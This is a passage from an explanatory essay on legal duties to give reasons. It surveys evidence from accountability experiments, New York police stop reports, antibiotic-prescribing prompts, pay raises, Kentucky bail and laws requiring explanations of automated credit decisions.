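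What the audience asks about also matters. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, business students put money into a product that then did badly, and had to decide how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision spent less than those who expected to be judged on the results.

Even under the right conditions, extra care helps only if it leads people to a better way of solving the problem. An official who doesn't know how to read a medical statistic can think about it for longer and still make the same mistake. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can make a bias worse when the biased option is the easiest one to justify.

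A later review by Hall and colleagues (2015) found equally mixed results. It lists experiments in which accountable people wasted resources, relied more on stereotypes about age, or wrote flawed performance evaluations. Knowing the audience can distort such evaluations. Richard Klimoski and Lawrence Inks found in 1990 that people who expected to give an employee feedback in person moved their ratings toward the employee's own opinion of the work.

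Legal duties to give reasons meet some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A benefits examiner knows before she opens a file that she will have to explain a refusal, and courts that apply *State Farm* look at how an agency reached its decision. But the examiner also knows roughly what her reviewers will accept, and she may not write anything until she has made up her mind. A trial judge can likewise learn the appeal court's views from its past opinions. Lower courts are supposed to follow higher ones, so agreeing with those views is a benefit, but a different one from the careful thinking that supporters of the duty usually have in mind.

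### Party loyalty and cost-benefit analysis

US agencies must give reasons for their regulations and, for major ones, estimate costs and benefits. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested simple versions of both requirements on nearly 8,000 Americans recruited to match the adult population. Each person considered one policy choice. Some first had to explain their attitude in a few sentences, some to work through a cost-benefit calculation, some did both and some did neither.

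One choice concerned a highway bill, which the researchers randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. For the cost-benefit calculation, participants stated how much they would pay to save 30 minutes on a trip. They multiplied this amount by 10 billion, the number of times the bill would save someone 30 minutes, and subtracted the bill's cost of $15 billion. The benefits exceeded the cost for anyone who valued half an hour at more than $1.50, whichever party had proposed the bill. Participants could ignore the result when making their choice.

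A second group chose between two responses to a disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. People usually gamble more when the results are described as deaths prevented or allowed than when the same results are described as lives saved. The third choice was whether to expand crop insurance, which would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs, and the bias here is to ignore the difference. The table gives the results in percentage points.

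| Bias | Gap without the procedure | Change when people wrote reasons | Change when people weighed costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for a bill from one's own party | 29.7 | About 0 | −10.9 |
| More gambling when the options describe losses | 28.3 | −4.4 | −9.5 |
| More support for 2,500 jobs than for 500 (a bigger gap is better) | 0.2 | +10.1 | +5.3 |

Writing reasons did not reduce party loyalty, even though people wrote before they chose. It seems to have made them pay more attention to the number of jobs, but that result is borderline statistically significant. The effect of writing reasons on gambling could easily be due to chance. The calculation clearly reduced party loyalty, though almost two-thirds of the gap remained. It also reduced the framing effect, mainly among people who also wrote reasons. The framing effect was 27 points for those who did neither and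 13 for those who did both.

Chen and Libgober suggest that people who had to explain themselves could always give a vague but plausible reason for supporting their party. Someone can favor a highway bill because roads matter or oppose it because the government spends too much. The calculation directed participants' attention to what the bill would do. It reduced party loyalty about as much among those who got the arithmetic wrong as among those who got it right, so the change of focus may matter more than the answer. That comparison used smaller groups and is only suggestive.

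The results fit the example of the official who refuses licences, whose decisions depended on the range of acceptable excuses, not the effort of writing them. A calculation narrows that range but does not eliminate it, because a loyal partisan can still choose a convenient value for half an hour. Critics of real cost-benefit analysis complain that agencies manipulate it in much the same way.

The participants were members of the public who typed a few sentences into a survey. Nobody was going to question them about their explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of writing an explanation much more than the effect of accountability. An agency that expects a lawsuit has stronger reasons to take care, but also more practice at defending what it already wants to do.

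### Politicians who had to justify an answer

Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan (2020) compared politicians, who are practiced at defending their positions, with ordinary people. They showed 889 Danish city councilors and 2,109 members of the public user-satisfaction figures for two providers of elderly care and asked which provider performed better. One had satisfied 83% of its users and the other 75%, but participants had to calculate the percentages themselves. In the key versions of the experiment, one provider was municipal and the other private. Danish parties have disagreed for decades about contracting out such services, so the right answer was welcome to some participants and unwelcome to others.

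Before seeing the figures, some participants learned that they would have to justify their answer in writing, with an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people with the strongest views on private provision.

| | Right answer unwelcome | Right answer welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councilors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
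| Councilors, justification | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify themselves made the councilors more biased. It seems to have made members of the public less biased, but the evidence for that is weak and the change might be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the two groups reacted differently.

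In a separate experiment, Christensen and Moynihan recorded how long people looked at information about two schools. Councilors who had to justify their answer looked at the information for 29 seconds, compared with 24 for the others. This looks like the extra deliberation that Shapiro expected from a duty to give reasons, but the first experiment suggests that some councilors used such effort to protect their initial view.

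The effect appears to depend on experience in office. The requirement increased bias among councilors who had served for at least five years and had no detectable effect on those elected the year before. The experienced councilors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these supported their side, and more often wrote about other matters, such as fairness or staff training, when they did not. Christensen and Moynihan had not designed the study to compare new and experienced councilors, so this finding needs confirming, but it is what one would expect from Lerner and Tetlock's review for people with public commitments to defend.

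A councilor could fairly object that user satisfaction is not the only measure of good care. That objection would excuse the answers if he also discounted satisfaction when it favored his side. The instructions may also have contributed to the bias, because participants had to say what they would emphasize to *persuade* an opponent, which invited them to argue a case. They might have shown less bias if asked to list the evidence on both sides.

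The wording and timing of the request may also explain why justification seemed to help the Danish public but not partisan Americans. The Danes knew before they saw the figures that they would have to answer someone who disagreed, whereas the Americans explained their attitude to a bill after reading which party supported it, and had no particular reader in mind. Chen and Libgober point to another American experiment, by Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook (2014), in which party had substantially less influence on participants who were told to be even-handed and knew they would have to justify their judgement.

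None of these experiments tested career officials, who make most of the decisions for which the law requires reasons. Like politicians, career officials often have a policy to defend and years of practice defending it, but they don't have to look consistent to voters.

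## Field studies of rules that made officials, doctors and managers justify decisions

In 2013, New York's police department abruptly changed how its officers justified street stops. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop someone in the street only on reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the person is involved in a crime. New York officers recorded nearly 700,000 such stops in 2011. Between 2008 and 2012, about nine in ten of the people they stopped were not white, and nearly nine in ten stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

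### Written reasons for police stops

Officers recorded each stop on a form with check boxes and short fields. They were also supposed to describe the stop in their notebooks, but they did not have to hand the notes in. On March 4, 2013, lawyers suing the city over its stops asked a federal court to require a written justification for each one. The next day the chief of patrol, James Hall, ordered officers to photocopy their notes on why they had stopped each person and give the copies to a supervisor after every shift. Hall testified that the timing was a coincidence, while the plaintiffs' lead lawyer called it "gamesmanship pure and simple". Either way, officers probably had no warning and so no reason to change their behavior in advance.

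Mummolo, in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), examined about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops, and it was usually a knife. If he had simply compared this "hit rate" before and after the order, he would also have picked up the effects of later events, such as the city's defeat in court that August and the arrival of a new mayor and police commissioner. He therefore looked for a sudden jump on March 5 itself, using a method called a regression discontinuity design. The basic equation for each stop *i* is:

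weaponᵢ = α + τ · memoᵢ + s(dᵢ) + εᵢ

The variable *weapon* is 1 if the officer found a weapon and 0 otherwise, and *memo* is 1 from March 5 onwards and 0 before. *d* is the number of days from the order, and *s* is a trend that the researcher fits separately to the days before and after. The constant α sets the starting level, and ε is everything else that affects the result of a stop. τ is the jump in the hit rate on March 5. For example, if the earlier trend put the hit rate on that day at 3.6% and the later trend put it at 5.6%, τ would be 2 percentage points. The method assumes that nothing else affecting the hit rate changed suddenly on the same day. This is more plausible for one day than for a whole year, because crime and police staffing rarely change overnight.

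The table shows how much the results depend on the shape of the trend. Each range covers Mummolo's estimates with and without controls such as month and day of the week.

| Trend in the model | Rise in the hit rate (percentage points) | Change in weapon stops per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 to 5.1 | −61 to −108 |
| Straight line | 2.2 to 3.0 | −56 to −121 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.0 to 2.9 | −50 to −109 |
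| Cubic curve | 1.0 to 1.3 | −31 to −40 |

The highest estimate, 5.1 points, is the least reliable because it compares the average for all the years before the order with the average for all the years after. An increase of one to three points is more plausible. The estimates that used only stops made close to March 5 were less precise, but none was negative. For the number of stops, the cubic estimates and the smaller quadratic one could be due to chance.

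The number of stops that found a weapon did not detectably change that day, so the hit rate rose because officers made fewer stops that found nothing. Suppose officers make 200 weapon stops a day and find seven weapons, a hit rate of 3.5%. If they give up 80 stops that would have found nothing, they still find seven weapons in 120 stops, and the hit rate rises to 5.8%. The records don't show the 80 people a day who avoid being stopped.

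Stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors were demanding fewer of them, but the hit rate had stayed about the same. So making fewer stops was not enough to make officers more selective. Officers were already supposed to record details in their notebooks before the order, although lawyers for the people suing the city said that many did not. The order's main change was that a supervisor would now see what they wrote.

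Mummolo interviewed six officers by phone in 2015, and several of them remembered the order as a threat. "They're really watching us now," one recalled thinking. Another said that supervisors went over the notes "with a fine-tooth comb" and that officers had to protect themselves. Some then made stops only when they saw something highly incriminating. They still had a strong motive to make promising stops, because officers gain prestige by taking illegal guns off the street. Their account fits the sudden fall in stops, but six officers are too few to represent a department of more than 30,000, and these six did not all agree.

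### Could the officers have changed only the paperwork?

Officers write the records that researchers use to judge them. If officers had started recording unsuccessful weapon stops as, say, suspected burglaries, the hit rate for weapon stops would have risen even if nothing had changed on the street. Mummolo looked for three signs of this relabeling. It would have increased the number of stops for other suspected crimes, but stops fell across all categories. It would have lowered the hit rate for those other stops by adding failed weapon stops to them, but that rate barely moved. It would also have made the other stops more like weapon stops in details such as the suspect's age and the location, but they did not become more similar.

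Officers may also have begun leaving some stops unreported, which is harder to rule out. Mummolo argued that hiding a stop was riskier than reporting a fruitless one, because the person stopped might complain. The officers he interviewed thought uniformed colleagues were the least likely to hide stops, since people could identify them. When he repeated the analysis using only uniformed officers, the results were nearly the same.

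Later evidence shows that unreported stops are common. The court that ruled against the city in 2013 appointed an independent monitor, the NYPD Monitor, which estimates on its website that officers failed to report more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18% of the total, down from 40% in 2022. But underreporting can explain very little of the long decline in stops. A police spokesperson told Amsterdam News (2026) that reported stops had fallen from more than 680,000 in 2011 to under 30,000 in 2025. Adding the estimated unreported stops brings the 2025 total to only about 31,000.

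Most of that decline cannot be attributed to the 2013 order, because the court's ruling and the change of mayor came soon afterwards. Officers also found fewer weapons in later years, which might be a delayed downside of the order or a result of those other events. Mummolo found no sudden increase in homicides after the order.

He also found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in the hit rate. Earlier researchers had treated these gaps as a sign of bias, because officers who find weapons less often on the Black people they stop may be stopping them on weaker grounds. Across the whole period, he found some signs that the hit rate improved more for white suspects and in neighborhoods with more white residents, but the estimates for the days around March 5 were too imprecise to confirm this. The order seems to have made officers more careful in general without making them treat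 people of different races more alike.

### Stock phrases in stop reports

The fall in fruitless stops is partial evidence about outcomes, but it does not show whether officers gave their real reasons. In *Terry*, the Supreme Court required suspicion of a particular person. In *Following the Script*, Fagan and Geller (2015) analyzed the grounds that New York officers gave for 4.4 million stops and concluded that officers relied on shared "scripts of suspicion", which became more refined over time and varied with the suspect's race and the neighborhood. They argue that these scripts defeat the requirement of individual reasons, because officers learn which descriptions will satisfy a reviewer.

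Longer written accounts have not ended this. *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) reproduces stop reports by special teams that look for illegal guns. In November 2025, two officers on one Brooklyn team wrote reports four days apart, each describing a rectangular bulge that resembled the outline of a firearm and a man who behaved in "a nervous manner". Neither frisk found anything, and the same supervisor reviewed both reports.

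A stock phrase can still be true. In January 2025, officers on another team reported two stops 18 minutes apart. Both reports described a straight-edged object "at least 3 inches long and dense" that looked like part of a gun. One man had no weapon, but the other was carrying an imitation pistol. An officer who has seen many bulges made by guns may describe them all in the same words. Repeated wording is a reason to doubt the reports, but it doesn't show which ones are false.

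Body cameras allow a better check because a reviewer can compare the report with the footage. But Denerstein's team accepts the officer's written account unless the footage clearly contradicts it. A camera on an officer's chest may not show a small bulge across a dark street, so the team will accept many accounts whether or not they are true. The monitor's figures on lawful stops therefore depend partly on how well officers write their reports.

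For example, the team examined 365 stops that these special units made on their own initiative in 2025 to look for weapons. It judged 309 of them lawful, and 27 of those, or 8.7%, led to an arrest for possessing a weapon. The rate for the unlawful stops was 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 282 lawful stops without a weapons arrest, officers gave an acceptable reason but may have made an honest mistake, since a phone in a pocket also makes a rectangular bulge. They may also have stopped people on a hunch and added the bulge afterwards. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the officer noticed before deciding to make the stop.

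### Supervisors who found little wrong

The largest comparison of footage and paperwork is a study by City University of New York researchers, which Denerstein (2025) filed as *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk*. Retired New York judges reviewed body-camera footage and any police reports of stops from spring 2022, and at least two judges had to agree on each conclusion. They found that officers had stopped 1,569 people in the sample and filed no report for 365 of them, or 23%.

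The study found little evidence that officers left out their worst stops. The judges considered 72% of the reported stops and 71% of the unreported ones constitutional. They found 12% of the unreported stops unconstitutional, compared with 22% of the reported ones, because without a report they more often lacked information or failed to agree. This result also shows how much reviewers depend on the officer's written reasons, even when they have video.

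The judges found that 46% of the stops officers made on their own initiative were unconstitutional, compared with 11% of those that followed an emergency call or a witness's information. An officer who acts on what he saw is often the only source for his grounds, whereas an officer who responds to a call has a record of the grounds that someone else created.

Supervisors had read the same officers' reports and thought 11 of the 1,178 reported stops lacked reasonable suspicion, while the judges thought 117 did. Only two stops were among those both groups found lacking, so the supervisors were not merely applying a more lenient version of the judges' standard.

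The pattern continued after that study. *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report* (Denerstein, 2026) compares four reviews of police encounters from the last three months of 2025. The table gives the share of encounters that each reviewer considered unlawful.

| Reviewer | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's supervisor | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| The local command's own inspections | 7% | 16% | 11% |
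| The department's central auditors | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| The court monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |

The monitor reported that 91% of stops, 76% of frisks and 75% of searches were lawful. The share of lawful stops had varied between 86% and 94% since mid-2023, with no clear trend. Researchers have also begun to use AI to examine the footage on a larger scale. The NYPD Monitor's *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026) covers recordings from 2022 to 2024. It found unreported stops, racial disparities and unclear wording in officers' requests for consent to search, according to the University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* (2026).

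An officer whose reasons fail a review usually faces mild consequences. In the first half of 2025, the department's auditors judged 305 stops unlawful. Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, reports what the officers' commands did about them:

| Response by the command | Stops |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the officer | 150 |
| No action | 97 |
| Rejected the auditors' finding | 29 |
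| Entry in a performance feedback system | 21 |
| Formal discipline within the command | 8 |

Events in southern Brooklyn suggest that stronger consequences can get officers to file required reports. Senior officials summoned the area's commanders in December 2024 and January 2025 because officers were failing to complete the reports and faced little more than instruction or retraining. Before a third meeting in March, the commanders disciplined or reassigned repeat offenders and disbanded one team. A review then found only two encounters, or 1%, with missing paperwork. By January 2026 the officials had summoned the commanders again because the commanders had stopped disciplining repeat offenders. This evidence comes from one area and shows whether officers filed reports, not whether the reasons in them were good.

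Another rough comparison is possible because the department's central auditors mistakenly left out all stops by its Community Response Teams from September 2025 to March 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, the monitor judged 88% of those teams' stops lawful, compared with 81% and 76% for two similar kinds of team that the auditors did cover. The samples were small, and the teams may not have known that nobody was auditing them. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the audits alone made officers behave better.

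The officers in Mummolo's study said they feared in 2013 that supervisors would look for reasons to punish them, but by 2022 supervisors approved 99% of stops. Nobody tested supervisors' reviews in 2013 in the same way, so the scrutiny may have faded or may never have been as strict as officers believed. In Mummolo's data, the higher hit rate lasted until at least the end of 2015, though other changes could explain that. An order to submit reasons can change behavior as long as people expect someone to read those reasons critically. It is less clear how long people will keep expecting this if the reader approves nearly everything.

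### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

Daniella Meeker, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2016) had a control group, unlike the researchers in the New York case, who had to infer what would have happened without the order. They randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in the Boston and Los Angeles areas, with 248 clinicians, to different ways of discouraging antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections, which antibiotics do not help.

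*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot trial in which one method was a prompt in the electronic health record. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for an acute respiratory infection, an alert summarized the guidelines and asked for a written justification, which other clinicians could see in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record showed "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the doctor cancelled the order, neither a justification nor that sentence appeared.

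Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in the practices with this prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. Most of the improvement therefore happened without any duty to give reasons, perhaps because the control clinicians had also taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. After adjustment, the rate fell 7.0 percentage points more with the prompt than without it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), or about seven fewer unnecessary prescriptions per 100 such visits.

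The trial also tested monthly emails that told clinicians how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers. With these emails, inappropriate prescribing fell by 5.2 percentage points more than in the control group. A list of alternative treatments had no clear effect. Some practices received more than one method, and the researchers separated the effects statistically.

The benefit of the justification prompt did not last once the researchers switched it off. Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for another year. Using slightly different estimates, they found that the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% where clinicians had had to justify themselves and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. The gap shrank from about eight points to less than two, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who had received the comparison emails kept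 more of their improvement, as their rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3%.

This suggests that doctors learned little from the prompt that they did not already know. If having to explain themselves had changed their view of antibiotics, they should have kept prescribing fewer of them after the prompt was removed. Instead, they seem to have prescribed fewer only while doing so spared them an awkward entry in the record. The effect of the emails may have lasted better because they changed how clinicians saw themselves, but the trial did not test that explanation.

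The pilot, in a single Chicago clinic, found no benefit from the justification prompt. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among the 14 clinicians who received it and from 29.4% to 5.9% among the 14 who did not. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate prescription were almost identical in the two groups (odds ratio 0.98), but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and may have influenced one another. The larger trial avoided that problem by assigning whole practices, and its result deserves much more weight.

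In a 2024 trial led by Stephen Persell, 371 clinicians in 60 clinics received training, and some also received alerts about unnecessary tests and treatments for older patients. The alerts warned of possible harm, described professional norms and asked clinicians who went ahead to give a reason. With the alerts, annual prostate cancer tests fell by about nine more per 100 older men than with training alone. Certain unnecessary urine tests in older women fell by between five and six more per 100, and overtreatment of diabetes by only about one more per 100. The results support the general approach, but the trial can't show how much the request for a reason contributed, because every alert also contained the warning and the norm.

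Doctors could have evaded these rules by changing the diagnosis, much as officers could have relabelled weapon stops. Recording a bacterial infection instead of a cold, for example, would have avoided the alert. Persell and colleagues looked for a shift in diagnoses during the pilot and found none. But these trials measured prescriptions and did not test whether doctors' stated reasons were their real ones. A doctor who gives in to an insistent patient may write that the symptoms looked bacterial, and the prescribing data would not show that this reason was false.

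### Pay raises in one company

Emilio Castilla (2015) studied a large private company that based raises on performance. He had found that women, ethnic minorities and people born outside the United States received smaller raises there than white American-born men with the same performance scores, job, work unit and manager. Since the scores were the same, the gap arose after the evaluation, when managers set raises.

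The company responded by making managers accountable for these decisions. It set clearer procedures for awarding raises, created a committee that monitored managers' choices and could change them, and gave senior managers more information about pay across the company. Castilla compared raises for almost 9,000 employees before and after the change and found that the gap had shrunk.

This evidence from real pay decisions is encouraging, but weaker than the antibiotic trial. The study had no similar company without the reform for comparison, so part of the change could have had other causes, including embarrassment at learning about the gap. The company also introduced several measures together, so managers may have reconsidered small raises because they had to explain them, or the committee may have corrected the raises without changing the managers' minds.

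Unlike a police supervisor who reads one report at a time, the committee could see many raises together. It could notice when a manager gave different raises to a man and a woman with equal scores, even though each explanation might have sounded reasonable on its own. Lena, the invented warehouse employee, would have to sue to find a coworker to compare herself with.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

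A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk score for people awaiting trial. Court staff calculate the score from facts such as the person's criminal record. For people with low or moderate scores, the default recommendation became release without having to pay money. A judge could still demand money but had to give a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

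Megan Stevenson (2018) analyzed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges set money bail much less often immediately after the law took effect, but drifted back towards their old habits over the next few years. The share of defendants released before trial increased only slightly, even at first. The duty to explain remained in force throughout, so it was not enough to sustain the change.

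Alex Albright (2019) found that the law widened the gap between Black and white defendants in initial bail decisions. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more often. Individual judges were also more likely to override it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. Stevenson likewise found that white defendants gained more across the state, but she attributed this mainly to differences between counties. If Albright is right about individual judges, the duty left them enough freedom to treat similar defendants differently. That does not prove their stated reasons were pretexts, because two defendants with the same score can differ in ways the score does not capture.

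The law combined a risk score, a default and a duty to give reasons, so neither study isolates the effect of the reasons. In later work, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a lenient recommendation, and found that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions more likely. She suggests that this is because it gave judges some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while a judge who ignored it takes the blame alone. On this account, judges were at least as concerned about a future scandal as about having to write a few words to depart from the default.

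### Who read the reasons and what they could do

The studies differ too much in setting and method for anyone to rank the rules by the size of their effects. But the rules also differ in ways that could explain why some had more effect than others.

| Rule | Who read the reasons | What followed from a bad reason | What happened to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York stops, 2013 | A supervisor, after each shift | Officers feared punishment | Fewer fruitless stops at once |
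| New York stops, 2025 | A supervisor, with auditors checking a sample | Usually instructions or nothing | No clear trend in the share that was lawful |
| Antibiotic prompt | Other clinicians who opened the patient's record | Possible embarrassment | Seven points less inappropriate prescribing, until the prompt ended |
| Company pay | A committee, which could compare raises | The committee could change the raise | A smaller pay gap |
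| Kentucky bail | No routine reviewer | Usually nothing | A sharp change that faded |

The antibiotic trial shows that having to give reasons can change decisions even when bad reasons go unpunished. Nobody fined the doctors or overruled them, and perhaps nobody read most of what they wrote. But colleagues might read it, and doctors care what colleagues think of their medicine. As in laboratory experiments on accountability, the doctors also learned that they would have to explain themselves while they could still change their minds, because the prompt appeared before the prescription went through. Cancelling the prescription took less effort than writing a justification. New York police officers, by contrast, write their reports after the stop, when they can change only how they describe it.

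The people who read the doctors' reasons could also recognize a bad one more easily. Under the guidelines, almost nothing justifies an antibiotic for a common cold, so a doctor who prescribes one has to invent a symptom or admit to ignoring the guidelines. Kentucky judges, by contrast, could write "flight risk" about nearly anyone. A police supervisor who reads that an officer saw a rectangular bulge knows that such a bulge would justify a stop, but she was not there to see whether it existed. Threatening officers with more discipline may make them avoid doubtful stops, but it also gives them more reason to report a bulge when they do make a doubtful stop.

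## Laws that require explanations of automated decisions

A lender that scores loan applications with software can have an exact record of what went into each refusal, which a police supervisor reading a stop report does not have. Several laws entitle people to part of this information, but the laws differ in who must explain and how useful the explanation is to the recipient.

### Three explanations of one loan refusal

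Suppose Nadia applies for a loan, and the lender's software awards points for four facts in her file. The lender approves anyone with at least 60 points, but Nadia gets 51.

| Fact | Nadia's file | Her points | Average points of applicants who just passed | Average points of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Time in current job | 7 months | 6 | 13 | 12 |
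| Missed payments in the past two years | One | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 9 years | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Total | | 51 | 61 | 64 |

The lender could explain the refusal in three ways:

- *How the system works:* "We award points for debt, time in your job, missed payments and credit history, and lend to applicants with 60 points or more."
- *Why this case came out as it did:* "We refused your application because of your time in your current job and your debt payments."
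- *What would change the result:* "We would have approved you if your debt payments had been below 35% of your income."

All three are true. A description of the points system would help a consumer group that thinks time in a job should not count. The reasons for the refusal would help Nadia find a mistake, such as a record of seven months in her job when she has worked there for 17. But they might also lead her to wait until she has worked there for a year. That would earn her the maximum of 14 points for time in a job and bring her total to 59, so the lender would refuse her again. Cutting her debt payments to below 35% of her income would earn her 20 points for debt and bring her total to 63.

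True reasons can be even less helpful when several rules each require a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States who have too many assets and a home they could live in. Either fact disqualifies them. When a language model was given the rules and the application, it mentioned only the assets. If the family reduce their assets and reapply, they will be refused again because of the home.

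Arunkumar counts an explanation as useful if changing the facts it cites, and nothing else, could reverse the refusal. A refusal may have several reasons, each a set of facts that is enough for refusal on its own. The explanation must then cite at least one changeable fact from every reason. He applied this test to explanations by 20 language models. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% failed the test. The strongest models did much better, passing in 92% to 99% of the cases with several reasons. He sampled from all possible combinations of facts, so these rates do not show how often real applicants face the problem.

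The law that applies to Nadia determines which explanation she can expect.

| Law | Who must explain | What Nadia could learn | What she could do next | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The principal reasons for the refusal | Reapply, or sue if the lender broke the notice rules | 1970s |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whoever made the automated decision, possibly a credit agency | How her data led to the result | Ask a person to reconsider, and contest the decision | 2018 |
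| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The lender using the AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Use the answer in a challenge under other laws | August 2026, on paper |
| Colorado's 2026 act | The lender | The principal reasons and the software's role | Correct her data and ask for human review | January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | The business using the software | The software's logic and output | Opt out, or appeal to a person | January 2027 |

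### Refusal notices in US credit law

Congress added the duty to give reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly to expose discrimination and partly to show people what was wrong with their applications. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. It can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

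The law still requires little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can write "length of employment" without adding that it was too short. If the lender uses a points system, the commentary also lets it choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average among people who only just passed or the average among all applicants. Nadia's largest shortfall is in time in her job by the first method (7 points) and in debt by the second (10 points). A lender that listed only the largest shortfall could therefore lawfully give either reason, although only a change in her debt would have got her the loan. If it listed both, she still would not know which one to work on.

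The choice is harder with a complex model, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others and there is no simple column of points to compare. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB addressed lenders that use such models and, in a passage quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular, from 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form if that was not the actual reason.

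The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the bureau itself considers guidance generally non-binding and believes it creates no substantive rights. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither exempts complex models. But lenders have less reason to fear that the bureau will question a vague notice.

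Nadia has few ways to use her notice against the lender. If the lender relied on a credit report, another federal law entitles her to a free copy, and she can dispute any errors with the credit agency. She can sue if the lender gave no reasons or inadequate ones, but she has no general right to make it reconsider.

Nobody seems to have measured whether refusal notices changed who gets credit. The duty has applied across the country since the 1970s, so researchers have no obvious group of lenders without it to use as a comparison. They could study business loans instead, because companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue get reasons only if they ask, while lenders owe smaller companies something closer to a consumer's notice. A researcher could compare refusals just above and just below that threshold, but the contrast is small because the larger companies can still ask. The antibiotic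 trial and the New York police order are a poor guide to the effect of refusal notices, because they required a person to write each justification, whereas a lender's software can produce a notice without anyone reconsidering the loan.

### The European right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the right to information covered only how the system works or also why it reached a particular result.

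The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide who must provide the information. A German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general method, but it kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency and the bank could each have sent her to the other.

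The Court ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because a credit agency's automated check found that she was not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data to reach that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that the agency might satisfy the duty by telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

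The ruling therefore brings the GDPR closer to the third explanation in Nadia's case, though the Court accepted this method without requiring it. The Court also held that trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. This could also make explanations more faithful, because the regulator or court can compare them with the actual calculation.

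Article 22 does not cover decisions that a person makes with the software's output as only one consideration. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers many of these. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the organization using the system must give the explanation, even when a human takes part in the decision.

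The start date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is open to dispute. An amendment published on July 24, 2026 postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules are in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and will apply to credit scoring and similar uses from December 2, 2027. The Act's general start date remained August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect on that date. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its system will not legally count as high-risk until December 2027 and that it owes no explanation before then.

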